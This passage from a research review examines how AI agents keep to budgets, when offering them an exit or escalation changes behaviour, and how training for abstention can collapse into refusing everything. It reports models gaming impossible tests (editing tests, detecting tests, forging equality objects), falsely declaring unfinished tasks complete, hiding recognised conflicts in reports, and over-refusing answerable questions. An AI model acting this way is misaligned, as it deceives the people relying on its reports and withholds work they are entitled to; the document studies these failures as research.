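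The agents also used more steps and tokens in total when the budget was larger or the task was harder. The number of API calls depended on the task's difficulty and changed comparatively little with the budget, perhaps because combining calls doesn't reduce their number, so the agent can make fewer only by leaving some out.

These habits carried over to new budgets on AppWorld, where the better agents coped with step and API-call budgets between, below and above the six from training. The token-budget tests covered only values within the training range, and the BabyAI tests covered only the training values. The step-budget agents also kept most of their advantage on a harder set of 417 AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, and on ASTRA, a separate benchmark of 3,116 assistant scenarios involving email, calendars and contacts. ASTRA had been adapted so that agents wrote the same kind of code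 as in AppWorld, which made the transfer easier than it would be with a different interface.

### Effort levels in larger models

Large developers train for something similar, but the user usually chooses an effort level instead of a number of steps or tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model with 552 billion parameters, describes a setting from 1 to 100 that goes into the system prompt. During training, the reward includes a length penalty of

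k × (reasoning tokens / a reference length), up to a fixed maximum,

where k falls exponentially as the effort rises. Raising the effort by a set amount, τ, multiplies k by about 0.37. If τ were 25, for example, each token would cost about 7.4 times as much at an effort of 50, which DeepSeek's service calls "low", as at 100, which it calls "max". Training compares answers only with others at the same effort level, so a long answer at high effort doesn't lose out to a short one at low effort.

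Lamb and colleagues based Linear-Cost on this penalty, but used the budget to set the penalty per token. The original has no budget for the agent to exceed. At an effort of 50, each token carries a high penalty, but the run may still be long if the model keeps finding a use for more tokens. The total penalty is also capped, so once a run reaches the maximum, further tokens add no penalty and the agent has no further reason from the penalty to stop.

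The effort setting does control how many tokens the agent uses on average. Raising it from 25 to 100 used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens and increased the success rate on two coding-agent benchmarks, from 66.0% to 74.2% on DeepSWE and from 82.4% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Most of the gain came before the last step up to 100, which made agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for only marginal improvement. The DeepSeek team therefore recommends 100 only for the hardest tasks, which the user has to identify before the agent starts.

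A high effort setting can waste time on an easy task. *cua-speedrun* (2026) timed agents that operate a computer, looking only at tasks that a model completed at every effort level. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 3,024 seconds per task at high effort and 1,291 at low effort. There were only five such tasks, but the extra time did not raise the score on any of them. A higher effort level apparently makes the agent more thorough whether or not the task needs it.

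Moonshot AI used a different method to build effort levels into its 2.8-trillion-parameter model. According to the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), reinforcement learning covered several kinds of task and several levels of reasoning effort. Lamb and colleagues, who took Gate-Neg from this work, say that for agent tasks Moonshot trained a separate expert model for each effort level, using a reward that drops in a single jump. Moonshot then distilled the experts by training one model to reproduce their behavior. Each expert works at only one effort level, so it doesn't have to learn how to change its behavior with the setting. Gate-Neg's weaker results in small models that handle six budgets at once may therefore not apply here.

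Some developers do cut training runs off. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the effort setting determines each run's budget, and a run that exhausts it ends with no reward for correctness. This resembles Trunc, but Beam's reward also includes a linear length penalty, which gives the model a reason to save tokens before it reaches the limit. The small-model results therefore don't show that combining a cutoff with a length penalty is a mistake, but they are a reason to compare it with a version that lets some runs continue.

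Another approach sets the penalty for extra tool calls according to how many the task needs. *CARE-PO* (2026) trains one model with low and high settings for tool use. The method estimates before training how many calls each task requires, so an extra call uses up a third of the allowance on a three-call task but only a tenth on a ten-call task. The estimate stays fixed during training, since updating it from the agent's latest runs would tighten the target with each improvement. The reward multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor, so a failed run can never outscore a successful one by saving calls.

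### Ending on time without finishing

The budgets in the Apple and Oxford experiments were small. The largest token budget was 5,186 tokens for a whole AppWorld run, while DeepSeek tested its model across different scaffolds with up to 500 model calls per run and a context window of a million tokens. Pacing may be harder when the agent has to judge at step 50 what step 400 will require. Each agent in the Apple and Oxford experiments also managed only one resource. An agent with a step budget wasn't penalized for the tokens it used, so taking fewer steps doesn't necessarily lower the bill.

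The user also has to choose the budget, often without knowing how difficult the task is. The agents tended to use more when they had more, so a generous budget can lead them to use more than a task needs. A budget that is too small may make the task impossible, and the agents had no way to ask for more.

The agent's behavior in that case matters to anyone who relies on the compliance figures. The AppWorld instructions describe only one way to end a run, a call that marks the task as complete. An agent that failed a task within its step budget had therefore almost certainly declared unfinished work complete. Natural compliance counts such a run as keeping to the budget, and Gate-Neg scores it above a correct result delivered one step late. BabyAI has no such call. Its runs end when the agent completes its mission or after 50 turns, which is more than any of the budgets, so the agent could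 apparently comply only by succeeding.

None of this training included tasks made impossible on purpose, and most of the rewards give an agent no reason to abandon one early. Suppose an agent with a budget of 29 steps discovers at step 3 that it needs a password it can't get. Under Gate, it scores 0 whether it stops there or carries on to step 29. Gate-Neg, Dual and Sigmoid-Gate also score the two choices equally, because they apply no penalty until the budget has run out. An agent could learn to stay within every budget and still use all of it on an impossible task.

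Linear-Cost and Sigmoid do favor stopping early. With Linear-Cost, ending the run at step 3 scores about −0.05 and failing at step 29 scores −0.5. But the same penalty applies when a task is hard but solvable. If the agent expects to need all 29 steps, continuing from step 3 is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above about 45%. The agent has to know that chance to use such a reward well. In their replays, Lin and colleagues found that skill at a task was only weakly related to skill at judging the chance of success. The Apple and Oxford results break down resource use by task difficulty but not by whether the run succeeded, so they don't show whether agents trained with Linear-Cost gave up sooner on the tasks they were going to fail.

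## Does offering a way to give up or ask for help change what agents do?

Many agents can officially end a run only by declaring the task complete, so an agent with an impossible task must either keep going or falsely claim success. Developers can add an option to give up or ask for help with a few lines of prompt or an extra tool, without retraining the model, and the effect can be large. In one experiment, an option to flag a task for a human cut GPT-5's cheating on impossible coding tasks from 54% to 9%. But agents often ignore such an option unless the instructions also specify when to use it, and agents that use it readily can end up giving up on tasks they would have solved.

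### Forms of exit

The simplest way to let an agent quit is to add an exit action. The model writes EXIT instead of its next move, and the scaffold ends the run. A developer can also instruct the agent to quit when it is unsure and explain why in its last message. A reporting tool sends a person a description of the problem and may or may not end the run. A separate checker can stop a run without the agent reporting a problem. Every few steps, the scaffold prompts a model with the history of the run to decide whether to stop.

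For the coding agent without a database password, EXIT would save money but would not tell the user why the agent had stopped. A quitting message or a report could name the missing password, and a checker might detect that the agent had tried to log in four times.

### Permission to quit and instructions to quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. Every request is harmless but leaves out something important, and the simulation steers the agent toward situations where a careless step does damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to send all his Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

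Each model worked with three prompts. The ordinary prompt didn't mention quitting. The permission prompt added that the agent could quit at any time. The instruction prompt required the agent to quit if no available action was safe, or if it needed more information to act carefully, but not while it could still gather that information safely. One of the 12 models, Qwen3-32B, also scored every run, including its own, for safety and for helpfulness, each from 0 (worst) to 3 (best).

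| Model | Safety: ordinary | Safety: permission | Safety: instructions | Tasks quit: permission | Tasks quit: instructions | Helpfulness: ordinary → instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 34% | 72% | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 30% | 58% | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 1% | 12% | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.30 | 3% | 35% | 1.05 → 0.92 |
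| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 1% | 0% | 0.78 → 0.81 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.18 | 10% | 25% | 1.00 → 0.97 |

Instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40, while merely permitting agents to quit raised it by 0.17, so the wording evidently matters more than the option. Under the ordinary prompt, agents could already end a run with a final message, which is how quitting works. In the Bitcoin task, the agent with permission to quit noticed there were two addresses but sent the money to the first one, while the agent with instructions stopped and asked which address to use.

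Not all of the improvement came from quitting. When the prompt only gave permission to quit, Qwen 3 8B quit just 4 of the 144 tasks. Even if each of those had gone from the worst safety score to the best, the average would have risen by 0.08, but it rose by 0.33. The extra wording may have made the model more careful in the runs it continued, or the scores may be noisy. The study had no prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, which would have helped separate the effect of urging caution from the effect of allowing the model to quit.

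The small average loss of helpfulness is also weak evidence that the quitting instructions do little harm. The six proprietary models, which quit most often, lost 0.10 on average, while the open-weight models gained 0.04. GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of its score. Most of the models started at around 1, which the scoring guide calls "unsatisfactory", so their scores had little room to fall. And because every task contained a trap, the experiment doesn't show how often the same instructions would make an agent quit an ordinary task.

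### Agents in simulated houses

Agents need a way to stop when they are stuck, not only when they might take a harmful action, as in ToolEmu. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, gave four open-weight models up to 40 steps to complete household chores, science experiments and navigation puzzles, all described in text. In what they call intrinsic exit, the agent itself writes EXIT to stop. In extrinsic exit, the same model also acts as a checker after every step, looking for signs that the run is looping, finished or hopeless. A combined version stops only if the checker finds such a sign and the agent then confirms it.

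The table averages their results over the four models and these three kinds of task.

| Exit | Tasks solved | Subgoals reached | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 50.2% | 31.0 |
| Agent writes EXIT | 24.6% | 44.2% | 24.6 |
| Checker | 25.5% | 42.1% | 15.3 |
| Checker, confirmed by agent | 30.4% | 48.9% | 27.3 |

Lu and colleagues describe the losses as minor, but the checker cut the number of solved tasks by nearly a quarter while halving the steps. That may still be worthwhile if there are always more tasks waiting, since 100 steps produced about 1.7 solved tasks with the checker, compared with 1.1 when the agents had no exit. When the agent had to write EXIT itself, the figure was 1.0, so on average that exit did not improve efficiency. Confirmation protected most of the successes but saved only 12% of the steps.

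The effects also varied widely between models. On household chores, Mistral-24B solved 58.2% of the tasks with no exit, 57.5% with the checker and only 31.3% when it could write EXIT. The checker worked well for Llama 3.1 8B on the same chores, cutting its runs from 33.4 steps to 9.6 while its success rate fell from 23.1% to 20.9%. On the navigation puzzles, the checker ended that model's runs after 6.6 steps on average, and success fell from 41.1% to 16.1%. The researchers had already chosen stricter or milder wording for each model, because a strict checker prompt made Llama 3.1 70B quit too easily. A developer would probably have to repeat this tuning for every new model and kind of task.

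### Handing over to a stronger agent

Stopping early is more useful if another model can use the remaining steps. In a further test on 134 household chores, Lu and colleagues had Mistral-24B start each task. If the checker stopped it, Llama 3.1 70B took over with the rest of the 40 steps. The success rate was more than 10% higher than when Mistral worked alone under the same limit.

Llama finished about 15 of the tasks that Mistral had abandoned. Mistral had solved roughly half of those in its run without an exit option, so only seven were new successes. Two other tasks that Mistral had solved alone went unsolved after the handover. The comparison holds the number of steps equal but not their cost. When Llama did every task from the start, it solved 76.1% and needed fewer steps than Mistral, so the handover makes sense mainly where the stronger agent is too expensive to use throughout.

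### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Coding agents can also finish an impossible task by cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in two existing sets of coding tasks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. In some tasks they changed one expected value so that, for example, a function specified to return 2 had to return 3. In others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. A correct program can't pass the altered tests, so they counted every pass as cheating.

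On the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Some models edited the tests, although they were told not to in the prompt. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often the test had called it. GPT-5 once created an object that the program would treat as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

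These results came from a prompt that told the agent to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the specification. On short LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest prompt and 1% under this one, though o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On SWE-bench, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. The scaffold also gave the agent no way to quit, because it required a fixed number of turns and returned more test results after every failed submission.

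Zhong and colleagues then added an exit that ended the run at once if the agent submitted "flag_for_human_intervention". On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a relatively small loss of performance on the original, solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. Instructions alone had done little on the longer tasks in this study, unlike in ToolEmu, where agents needed instructions before an exit made much difference.

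The exact rates may be off because some of the benchmark's altered test files were broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 SWE-bench tasks with a changed value and 66 of 348 with contradictory tests for this reason. Some of the files didn't compile. Zhong and colleagues had checked that their altered tests rejected the known correct repair, but a test file that can't run rejects it too. The fall from 54% to 9% is too large for these tasks to explain, since GPT-5 faced the same tasks with and without the exit.

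### Do newer models still need an exit?

Some models apparently don't cheat even when a test contradicts the specification. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) built 20 small Python tasks, each with four valid tests and one that contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs and reported the bad test in 238. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3 in 69%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 120.

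Every agent ended its run with a written report, where it could have explained the conflict. In 97% of the cheating runs, the model's reasoning showed that it had recognized the conflict, but only 30% of the reports explained it clearly. The exception was Kimi K3, which usually made its code fit the bad test and then told the user it had done so.

The prompt was partly responsible for the cheating. Ozer and Nti asked for code that followed the specification, but also said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. In a later round, they added that the specification came first, that the agent should leave the bad test failing, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. Cheating fell to zero in 280 runs across all seven models. The researchers designed this round after seeing the earlier results, and the tasks were tiny. In ImpossibleBench, strict wording worked far better on short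 tasks than on long ones, so a similar prompt may be less effective in a large program.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested the separate effects of a reporting tool and a written policy against cheating. Eight models attempted nine programming problems with and without the tool, and with and without the policy. The problems are solvable, but their automatic checkers are faulty, and some reject correct solutions. The table shows how often the models cheated, with each figure based on 360 runs.

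| | No reporting tool | Reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| No written policy | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 5.3% |

The policy worked better than the tool, and the two together worked best. Agents also used the tool more often when they had the policy, in 26.4% of runs compared with 16.4% without it. A tool with no guidance at all would probably be less effective than the table suggests, because the prompt that introduced the tool described reporting as always better than gaming the tests.

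Gomez counted any edit to the test files as cheating. In 70 of the 193 cheating runs, the agent edited a test file but still submitted a correct solution. Excluding these runs would lower the cheating rates.

The run continued after an agent used this tool, whereas the flag in ImpossibleBench ended it. The tool's reply invited the agent to mention the defect in its submitted solution. That may be why the agents solved about as many problems with the tool and policy (52.5%) as without them (50.6%), and why the cost per run didn't fall. In 153 of 154 reports, the agents named the real defect. However, every problem on which they had the tool contained a defect, so the experiment could not measure how often they would report defects in sound tests.

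With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely. The other two, both Gemini models, still cheated. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated slightly more often with only the tool or only the policy than with neither. Missing exits also matter outside benchmarks. Gomez notes that OpenAI's review of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four contributing patterns.

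### Quitting when a question would do

Bonagiri and colleagues concede that quitting is a coarse response to an ambiguous request. In the Bitcoin task, one question would resolve the ambiguity. Suppose success is worth 10 points, minus 3 for the remaining work and 1 for the user's time if the agent asks a question. If the answer makes success nearly certain, asking is worth about 6 points, compared with 0 for abandoning the task.

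Giving up and asking for help can look alike in practice. The agent that quit the Bitcoin task, for example, ended by asking for the right address. The difference is whether the scaffold keeps the run open for an answer or discards the work. An agent could have both a question tool that pauses the run and a quit action that ends it, but none of these experiments tested whether agents choose well between them.

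### Quitting too easily, or not at all

Offering an exit risks making agents quit solvable tasks, and the household experiments measured this risk most directly. The ToolEmu and faulty-checker experiments offered an exit only on tasks that had something wrong with them, where using it was usually reasonable. Before adding an exit, a developer can test it on tasks the agent already solves and count how many the agent then abandons.

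Weak models may quit too rarely. Even with explicit instructions, the three Llama models in the ToolEmu experiment quit at most 8% of tasks, and their safety scores hardly moved. But larger or stronger models don't always quit more. Qwen 3 8B quit 35% of tasks, while the 32-billion-parameter version quit only 6%. Claude Opus 4.1, among the strongest models tested in ImpossibleBench, responded little to the flag. A low quit rate isn't always a fault, since GPT-5 rarely quit but was already the safest model under the ordinary prompt.

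If a model ignores the option to give up or ask for help, a developer can change how that option is offered before resorting to training. This worked when Matter gave Qwen3.5-Plus a separate reporting tool. A developer can go further and add a checker, which asks a model after every step whether the agent should stop. That model can still answer wrongly. Llama 3.1 8B answered well on household chores but badly on navigation puzzles.

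## How can training reward giving up or escalating without teaching agents to quit?

Training can reward an agent for giving up when it should, which goes further than adding a prompt or a tool. But giving up is easier to learn than solving tasks. In one experiment, a model stopped answering questions that it could still get right about 95% of the time. The methods that avoided this either kept the model attempting tasks during training or left the model unchanged and trained a separate predictor to decide when to stop. Nearly all the evidence comes from single questions rather than long agent runs, and there is very little on training agents to ask for help.

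### The threshold a reward sets

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −w and giving up scores r. An attempt with a chance p of success has an expected score of p − w(1 − p), so giving up scores better when

p < (r + w)/(1 + w).

If giving up earns 0.2 and failure earns 0, the threshold is 0.2. If giving up earns 0 and failure earns −1, the threshold is 0.5. A developer who wants a threshold of 0.2 could also assign 0 to giving up and −0.25 to failure. GRPO would treat this the same as the first version, because shifting or scaling all the rewards together doesn't change its relative scores.

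Research on abstention often uses scores of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that, however hard the questions are, this fixes the threshold above which answering scores better than declining at a 50% chance of success. It instead varies the reward for declining with the model's success rate on each question. Declining earns 1 if all the model's attempts fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. The threshold stays at 50%, since an attempt with that chance of success also scores 0 on average. But the new reward strengthens the signal on both sides of the threshold, and on a hopeless question the gap between declining and trying doubles from 1 to 2.

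### How a beginner learns to quit

An agent that succeeds on only 5% of its early training tasks will score higher by quitting under either of these reward schemes. If success scores 1, failure 0 and giving up 0.2, trying averages 0.05. If failure instead scores −1 and giving up 0, trying averages −0.90. An agent that learns to quit at this stage misses the practice that might have raised its success rate to 60%.

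GRPO speeds this up. Suppose success scores 1, quitting scores 0 and failure scores -1, and in a group of eight runs one quits and the other seven try. At a 5% success rate, all seven fail about 70% of the time, which puts the run that quit 0.875 above the group's average. Quitting stays above average unless at least four of the seven succeed, so training makes quitting more likely almost every time it happens. Once all eight runs quit, they all score zero and the agent learns nothing more.

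*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this collapse in Llama 3.1 8B, trained on factual questions with scores of 1, 0 and −1. At a batch size of 64, the model soon declined every question. Larger batches reduced the problem, but accuracy still fell early in training. Most groups that influenced whether the model declined contained wrong answers and refusals but no right answers, as in the example above. Lin and colleagues' Sokoban model similarly learned to answer "impossible" every time.

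Mendi and Bent (2026) ran into the same lack of contrast between runs in *Why2Speak*, where they trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. On some prompts, every sampled run confidently made the same wrong choice. They found no meaningful improvement over the untrained model, even after increasing the usable training signal by an estimated five to ten times.

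### Quitting questions the model can answer

A model can also collapse into always abstaining when it is good at many of its tasks. Suppose it has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half its questions and a 20% chance on the rest. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −4.5, and abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above about 0.82. Easy questions average 0.45 points when answered and hard ones average −3.4, so the best policy is to answer only the easy ones. But training may mostly adjust the model's general tendency to answer, which affects easy and hard questions alike. Answering everything averages −1.475 points per question, so training would lower that tendency until the model stopped answering the easy questions too.

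Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model (a KL penalty), which ought to prevent this. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it doesn't. If a is the probability that the model answers, then the training signal from the reward and the pull back towards the original model are both multiplied by

a(1 − a).

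This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers one time in 10,000. Once a model has almost stopped answering, training therefore does very little to make it answer more or less often.

Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. On 500 easy questions that were not in the training set, the median probability that the model would answer fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control where the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, so the reward signal from the hard questions had evidently trained it to decline the easy ones.

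A developer would not see the problem in the training curve, because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, stayed that way for about 6,000 more, and then recovered on most of the easy questions. A developer who stopped training before it recovered would have had a model that refused almost everything.

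GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty size that the developer chose. Suppose seven of eight runs decline and one answers. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the lone answer scores about +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 4.5. A developer who chose 4.5 to set a confidence threshold of 0.82 for answering is then training with a threshold of 0.5.

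The collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points on average, and Che and colleagues built their training mixtures to meet that condition. With a penalty of 1 instead of 4.5, answering everything in the example above would earn 0.1 points per question, so there would be no overall push towards declining. They also required the model to choose in its first word whether to answer or decline, so models that decline in free text may behave differently.

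### Keeping the model trying

Gao and colleagues prevent the collapse by making the reward for declining depend on the model's other attempts at the same question. Declining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any of those attempts is right, and 1 if none is. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use the new reward and the other half reward only right answers, so that the model keeps trying. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions from the same collection as its training data.

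| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Scores of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL gave more right answers than the untrained model. Compared with the model trained only to be right, it gave 27 points fewer wrong answers but also 13.6 points fewer right ones. If declining to answer does neither good nor harm, that tradeoff is worthwhile when a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

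Declining often is not always a sign of collapse. Qwen2.5-7B declined 83% of the questions after training with scores of 1, 0 and −1, which looks excessive next to KARL's 49.5%. By that scoring, though, it earned 6.8 points per 100 questions, compared with 2.1 for KARL. The untrained model gave almost twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so declining most questions was a reasonable response to the reward. (For Llama, KARL came out slightly ahead by the same measure, at 26.0 against 23.4.)

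It is also hard to train a model to give up if it never does so on its own. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers throughout the first stage, the model stopped declining altogether. The second stage couldn't restore refusals because the model never produced one to reinforce. *Knowing When to Quit: Diagnosing and Training LLMs to Abort Futile Reasoning* (2026) gets around this by adding refusals made from failed attempts to the training batch. Each one keeps the attempt's reasoning but replaces the final answer with a statement that the model can't solve the problem. The refusal scores 0 and the original failure −1, so training favors the refusal. Because the refusal comes after all the reasoning, these examples probably teach the model to withhold wrong answers more than to stop early.

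Che and colleagues propose taking the decision to decline out of training entirely. The model answers every question, and training also produces an estimate, c, of the chance that the answer is right. The score is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer applies a threshold to c only when the model is in use. The weight α has to be greater than 1, because otherwise a model can gain by answering badly and admitting it. If α were zero, a model with a 30% chance of being right could earn 0.79 by reporting 30%, but it could earn 1 by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and reporting 0%.

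In the tests, α was 2, and a small classifier estimated confidence from the model's internal state. The share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The opposite happened when the same model learned to decline through rewards. The researchers did not test confidence stated in words or confidence partway through a long task.

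### A separate predictor of success

Davidov and colleagues represent giving up with a special token that ends the model's reasoning and earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1. The reward represents the value of the fallback, such as passing the question to a person, and the model should give up once the chance that its final answer will be correct falls below that reward.

In Davidov and colleagues' experiments, though, the language model never learns to produce this token. They let it finish its solutions as usual and labeled each one right or wrong. They then trained a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) to predict that label from every position in the solution. When the model is in use, the probe estimates after every token how likely the solution is to be right, and ends the attempt if the estimate is too low. The model can't learn to quit because its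 training doesn't change.

They compared this rule with checks made once, either before the model started or after a fixed number of tokens. Some checks used the same kind of probe, some asked the model whether it could answer correctly, and some used a version of the model fine-tuned to either answer or abstain. The table shows each method's accuracy on the remaining problems when it gave up on 90% of a set of competition mathematics problems.

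| Model | No giving up | Best check at the start | Best check after 100 tokens | Check at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

Checking throughout is clearly better than checking once, but giving up on 90% of problems loses many right answers. Out of 100 problems, Qwen would finish ten and get about nine right, compared with 43 if it had attempted them all. The loss is smaller on school mathematics, where the two models start at 87% and 88% accuracy. Giving up on 10% of problems raised accuracy on the rest to 92%, which means four or five of every ten abandoned solutions would have been right. The rule therefore helps only if the fallback is worth nearly half as much as a right answer.

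The version fine-tuned specifically to decide when to abstain was often no more accurate on the questions it answered than if it had never abstained. A probe trained on school mathematics performed almost as well on competition problems as one trained on those problems. A probe trained on competition problems transferred slightly less well to school mathematics but still beat the other methods.

On average, the rule stopped attempts in the first half of the solution. When giving up on 10% of questions, it saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as a check at the start, and when giving up on 90%, it saved 92% to 95% as many. The reward does not penalize token use, so the model might earn more reward by continuing in case the attempt recovers, and giving up just before the final answer if it does not. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule does at least as well as a single later check only if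 attempts with poor prospects do not recover before that check. Penalizing each step would strengthen the case for stopping early.

### Showing the model where to stop

Liu and colleagues used CaRT's pairs of near-identical "stop" and "continue" examples to teach a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model when a simulated doctor had asked enough questions. The same model fine-tuned on an equal number of ordinary examples learned to stop more often as the conversation got longer, regardless of what the patient had said. A model trained on the pairs was most likely to stop when a new answer made the diagnosis much easier.

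On 100 new cases, the model trained with CaRT made more correct diagnoses than a simple rule of always stopping after a fixed number of questions, set to match the model's average. The untrained model and the one with ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as the simple rule. On 200 cases from dermatology, a specialty not covered in training, CaRT's advantage was smaller, and the other two models did worse than the simple rule. CaRT also taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model when to stop reasoning about competition mathematics, and that model was more accurate than the untrained one and used fewer tokens. Adding reinforcement learning made conversations and reasoning longer but did not improve accuracy on the mathematics problems.

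The pairs contributed more to these results than the written reasons did. Liu and colleagues tested whether the models could tell conversations with enough information from nearly identical ones without it. The untrained model was right 57% of the time, a model trained on the pairs alone 85%, and a model trained with the full method only 66%. The researchers argue that the reasons still help the model generalize, because a simple classifier using the fully trained model's internal activations did better on unseen conversations (77% against 65%), but that is a difference of only four conversations out of 31. Adding the reasons did improve performance in complete conversations.

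CaRT needs cases in which one answer makes a large difference. Writing a research report doesn't provide them, because each new section may make the report slightly better or slightly worse. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter agent that writes a report, looks for sections that need more depth, and expands them or stops. Its developers found that even the larger models they wanted it to learn from tended to keep expanding the report indefinitely or stop arbitrarily.

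They therefore made the larger model keep expanding well after it had stopped being useful, and scored every draft. For example, if five successive drafts scored 60, 68, 71, 70 and 66, they would cut the run after the third and label that as the stopping point. The agent first learned from these shortened runs. Reinforcement learning then rewarded individual skills, including stopping at the right time, and finally the quality of the whole report.

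On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, the agent's score rose from 46.7 after the first stage to 50.1 after the last. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research system scored 49.7. These figures cover the whole system, including its method of alternating between writing and planning, so they do not show how much the relabeling contributed. Relabeling also has two likely weaknesses. Scores from a language model are noisy, so the highest-scoring draft may rank first partly by luck. Picking the best draft also ignores how many rounds of research it took, so five more rounds would count as worthwhile even if they improved the report by a fraction of a point. Subtracting a penalty for each round before choosing the best draft would fix this second weakness.

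### Acting on missing information

Some models notice that they should stop but carry on anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues saw this on problems with a missing number. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on questions with insufficient information, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model noticed the gap 45% of the time but declined to answer only 19% of the time.

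Their remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide at the start whether the question has enough information. If it concludes that something is missing, it must stop at once and say so. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 1,091 examples of this format, including both answerable and unanswerable questions, and then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of the two. The main part of the reward was as follows:

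| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has enough information | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lacks information | – | 0 | 1 |

The model could also earn points for following the format and for acting in line with its own judgment. A small length term, applied only to failures, favored shorter responses when the model wrongly answered an unanswerable question and longer ones when it failed on an answerable one.

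This reward discourages a model from declining every question. If half the questions lack information, always declining averages zero, while always answering averages up to 0.5. If the model would certainly solve a question with nothing missing, declining has a higher expected reward than answering only when the model is more than two-thirds sure that something is missing.

The next table compares Judge-Then-Solve with the untrained models, the same models prompted to check for missing information first, and reinforcement learning with only the main reward. The averages include history, science and medical questions, although the training problems were mostly mathematical.

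| Model and method | Unanswerable questions declined | Tokens on unanswerable questions | Right answers on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, untrained | 18.6% | 2,606 | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, prompt | 52.7% | 715 | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek, main reward only | 52.7% | 1,765 | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 349 | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 21.1% | 2,839 | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, prompt | 65.8% | 960 | 94.0% |
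| Qwen3-30B, main reward only | 63.6% | 1,200 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 343 | 93.4% |

After training, both models declined more than 99% of the time when they detected missing information. Qwen's remaining problem is that it failed to detect the gap in about 27% of unanswerable questions, the same rate as with the prompt. The prompt produced most of Qwen's improvement without training, though Judge-Then-Solve used far fewer tokens. The DeepSeek model needlessly declined 7.6% of answerable questions, and Qwen declined 5.3%. Gu and colleagues consider this an acceptable tradeoff in medicine and other areas where an unsupported answer can do serious harm.

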